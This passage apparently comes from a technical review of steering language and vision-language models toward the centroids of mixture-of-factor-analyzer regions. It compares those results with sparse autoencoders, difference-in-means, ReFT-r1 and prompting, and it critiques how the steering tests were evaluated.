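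### Steering text towards a centroid

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues used the large mixtures trained on general text. They randomly chose 250 regions from each mixture at two layers of each model and moved activations towards those regions' centroids while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried 15 values of α, with eight completions for each. GPT-4o-mini rated every completion from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's label.

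The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low. For example, a concept rating of 2 and a fluency rating of 0.5 give 0.8, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25. Each region's result is its score at the best α.

MFA's median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama. MFA also beat difference-in-means in most settings, except at layer 8 of Llama. Difference-in-means adds the difference between average activations with and without a concept. MFA's advantage came from higher concept ratings, since its text was on average slightly less fluent. Larger mixtures did not consistently improve the score.

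Telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than MFA, and so did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples by training it both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ReFT-r1, also found that prompting did better than every method that changes activations.

MFA's lead over SAEs is less certain than it appears from the medians, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. Researchers tested each MFA region against its own label and each SAE feature against its own description. A label such as "film genres" is easier to match than a description of one kind of punctuation. SAE results also depend on how researchers use the features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines on AxBench, contrary to Wu and colleagues' result.

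Appapogu and colleagues gave all methods the same six concepts, and MFA still had a higher concept rating than the SAE on Gemma-3-1B (1.37 versus 0.63). Differences in labels therefore can't explain the whole gap. Steering with MFA also produced 65 mentions of countries absent from the examples used to choose the region, compared with 24 for the SAE, so the region evidently covers more of the concept than those examples do.

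This test has its own bias, because it moved activations towards sampled points for every method and the SAE's points were centred on the origin. Moving an activation towards the origin weakens everything in it. The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that flat subspaces steered better in all four models when centred on a concept's average activation than on the origin. This is some evidence that location matters, but weakening the activation may explain part of the difference.

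### Regions shared by images and text

Models that process images and text put both into the same residual stream, so a region can contain activations from either. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) fitted MFAs with 8,192 regions to three layers in each of two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They took similar numbers of activations from image patches and caption text. They called a region mixed if neither kind made up at least 80% of its activations.

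| Model | Earliest layer tested | Middle layer | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 8, 16, 29) | 0 mixed regions | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (layers 9, 18, 27) | 464 mixed regions | 61 | 128 |

LLaVA receives image features only at its input, and images and text gradually come to share regions. Qwen3-VL also receives image features at several early layers, which fits its high count of mixed regions at layer 9. The pattern in each model stayed the same for thresholds from 70% to 90%, but mixed regions never exceeded 6% of the total.

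Some mixed regions seem to have a single meaning across images and text. One in Qwen3-VL contains pictures of polar bears and the words for them. But a region in LLaVA may not. It is labeled as space exploration and launches, but its strongest text examples include a tennis player and a pop artist who each "launch" something. Its images may be about rockets while its text is about the verb "launch".

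Kachko and colleagues steered both models by moving image tokens, text tokens or both towards the centroids of regions that contained mostly images or mostly text. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image tokens towards image regions scored 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an SAE designed for vision-language models and 0.09 for difference-in-means. The difference-in-means directions came from sentence templates, which puts them at a disadvantage on image tokens.

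Steering also worked between image and text tokens. Moving image tokens towards text regions scored 1.24, and moving text tokens towards image regions scored 0.92. This layer had no mixed regions, so steering across modalities doesn't require images and text to share regions. A later layer could process a text-like activation in an image position as if it were text.

Results near the output were much weaker. Difference-in-means often beat MFA there for text regions, and changing only the image tokens mostly failed. Kachko and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already incorporated the visual information into other parts of its computation.

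Forty people also rated 80 of the outputs, 20 for each method. The median score was 1.64 for MFA, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for the SAE and 0.30 for difference-in-means. Prompting scored slightly higher than MFA on LLaVA (1.84 to 1.81) but much lower on Qwen3-VL (0.91 to 1.43). The human scores correlated at about 0.73 with the language model's scores, which makes it less likely that MFA's advantage is an artifact of the automated judge.

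In a separate test without intervention, the researchers tried to match a photograph of each of 1,000 kinds of object with a picture of its written name. They described each activation by its MFA responsibilities and factor values. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, comparing these descriptions found the correct match 48.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for raw activations and 0.1% by chance. In LLaVA, accuracy on the same kind of matching stayed below 5%.

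The improvement in Qwen3-VL suggests that regions and offsets capture content that photographs and written words share. But raw activations may match poorly because a few neurons with huge values dominate the comparison. MFA reduces the influence of noisy neurons, and rescaling every neuron might achieve part of the same improvement.

### Replacing the activation

Moving an activation far towards a centroid also removes most of what was there before. If two activations x and y both move towards the same centroid, the difference between them becomes

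x′ − y′ = (1 − α)(x − y)

At α = 0.8, the largest value in these steering tests, only a fifth of the difference between the original activation and the centroid remains. The network may discard even that if the activation has crossed into a stable region around the centroid. Successful steering may then show only that the model can continue from a typical activation about films, not that the researcher changed the topic while preserving everything else.

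The steering scores can't distinguish these possibilities. The opening "I think that" has almost no content for steering to erase, and neither does the plain grey image that Kachko and colleagues used whenever they changed image tokens. Neither study rated whether the text still followed an instruction, which is the third rating in AxBench. Wu and colleagues include it because a model can write fluently about the intended concept while ignoring the user's request. They also choose the steering strength on one set of instructions and score it on another, whereas the two MFA studies chose and scored it on the same completions.

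Some evidence suggests that MFA doesn't simply erase the context. In the test by Appapogu and colleagues, which did include instructions, MFA scored 1.40 for following them, close to the SAE's 1.45, even though MFA's concept rating was much higher. Prompting scored 1.65. Across all the methods, however, instruction-following tended to worsen as the concept was expressed more strongly. Appapogu and colleagues also reduced α as the text went on, so the steering was weaker on later words and the text could return to the instruction more easily.

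RAVEL is a stricter test because it penalises any change to the other attributes. In Gemma, MFA scores 24 points higher than copying the entire activation for continents, which is good evidence of selective control, but its 3-point lead for countries is too small to be good evidence.

A better steering test would start with text that has several independent properties, such as a French letter complaining about a hotel. After moving its activations towards a region about films, researchers would check whether the text was still in French, still a letter and still a complaint. Tests of activation ranges and of DUNE's subunits already measure such side effects by counting damage to other classes or the loss of other objects. Researchers should also try moving the activation towards a randomly chosen member of the region. If that works as well as moving towards the centroid, any typical activation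 about films may produce the effect, and MFA's description of the region would add little.

Offsets are less likely to erase the context, since adding the same W_k v to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged. But a large offset could still outweigh everything else in the activation. Shafran and colleagues didn't score offsets in the steering test and give only examples of the words that offsets promote.
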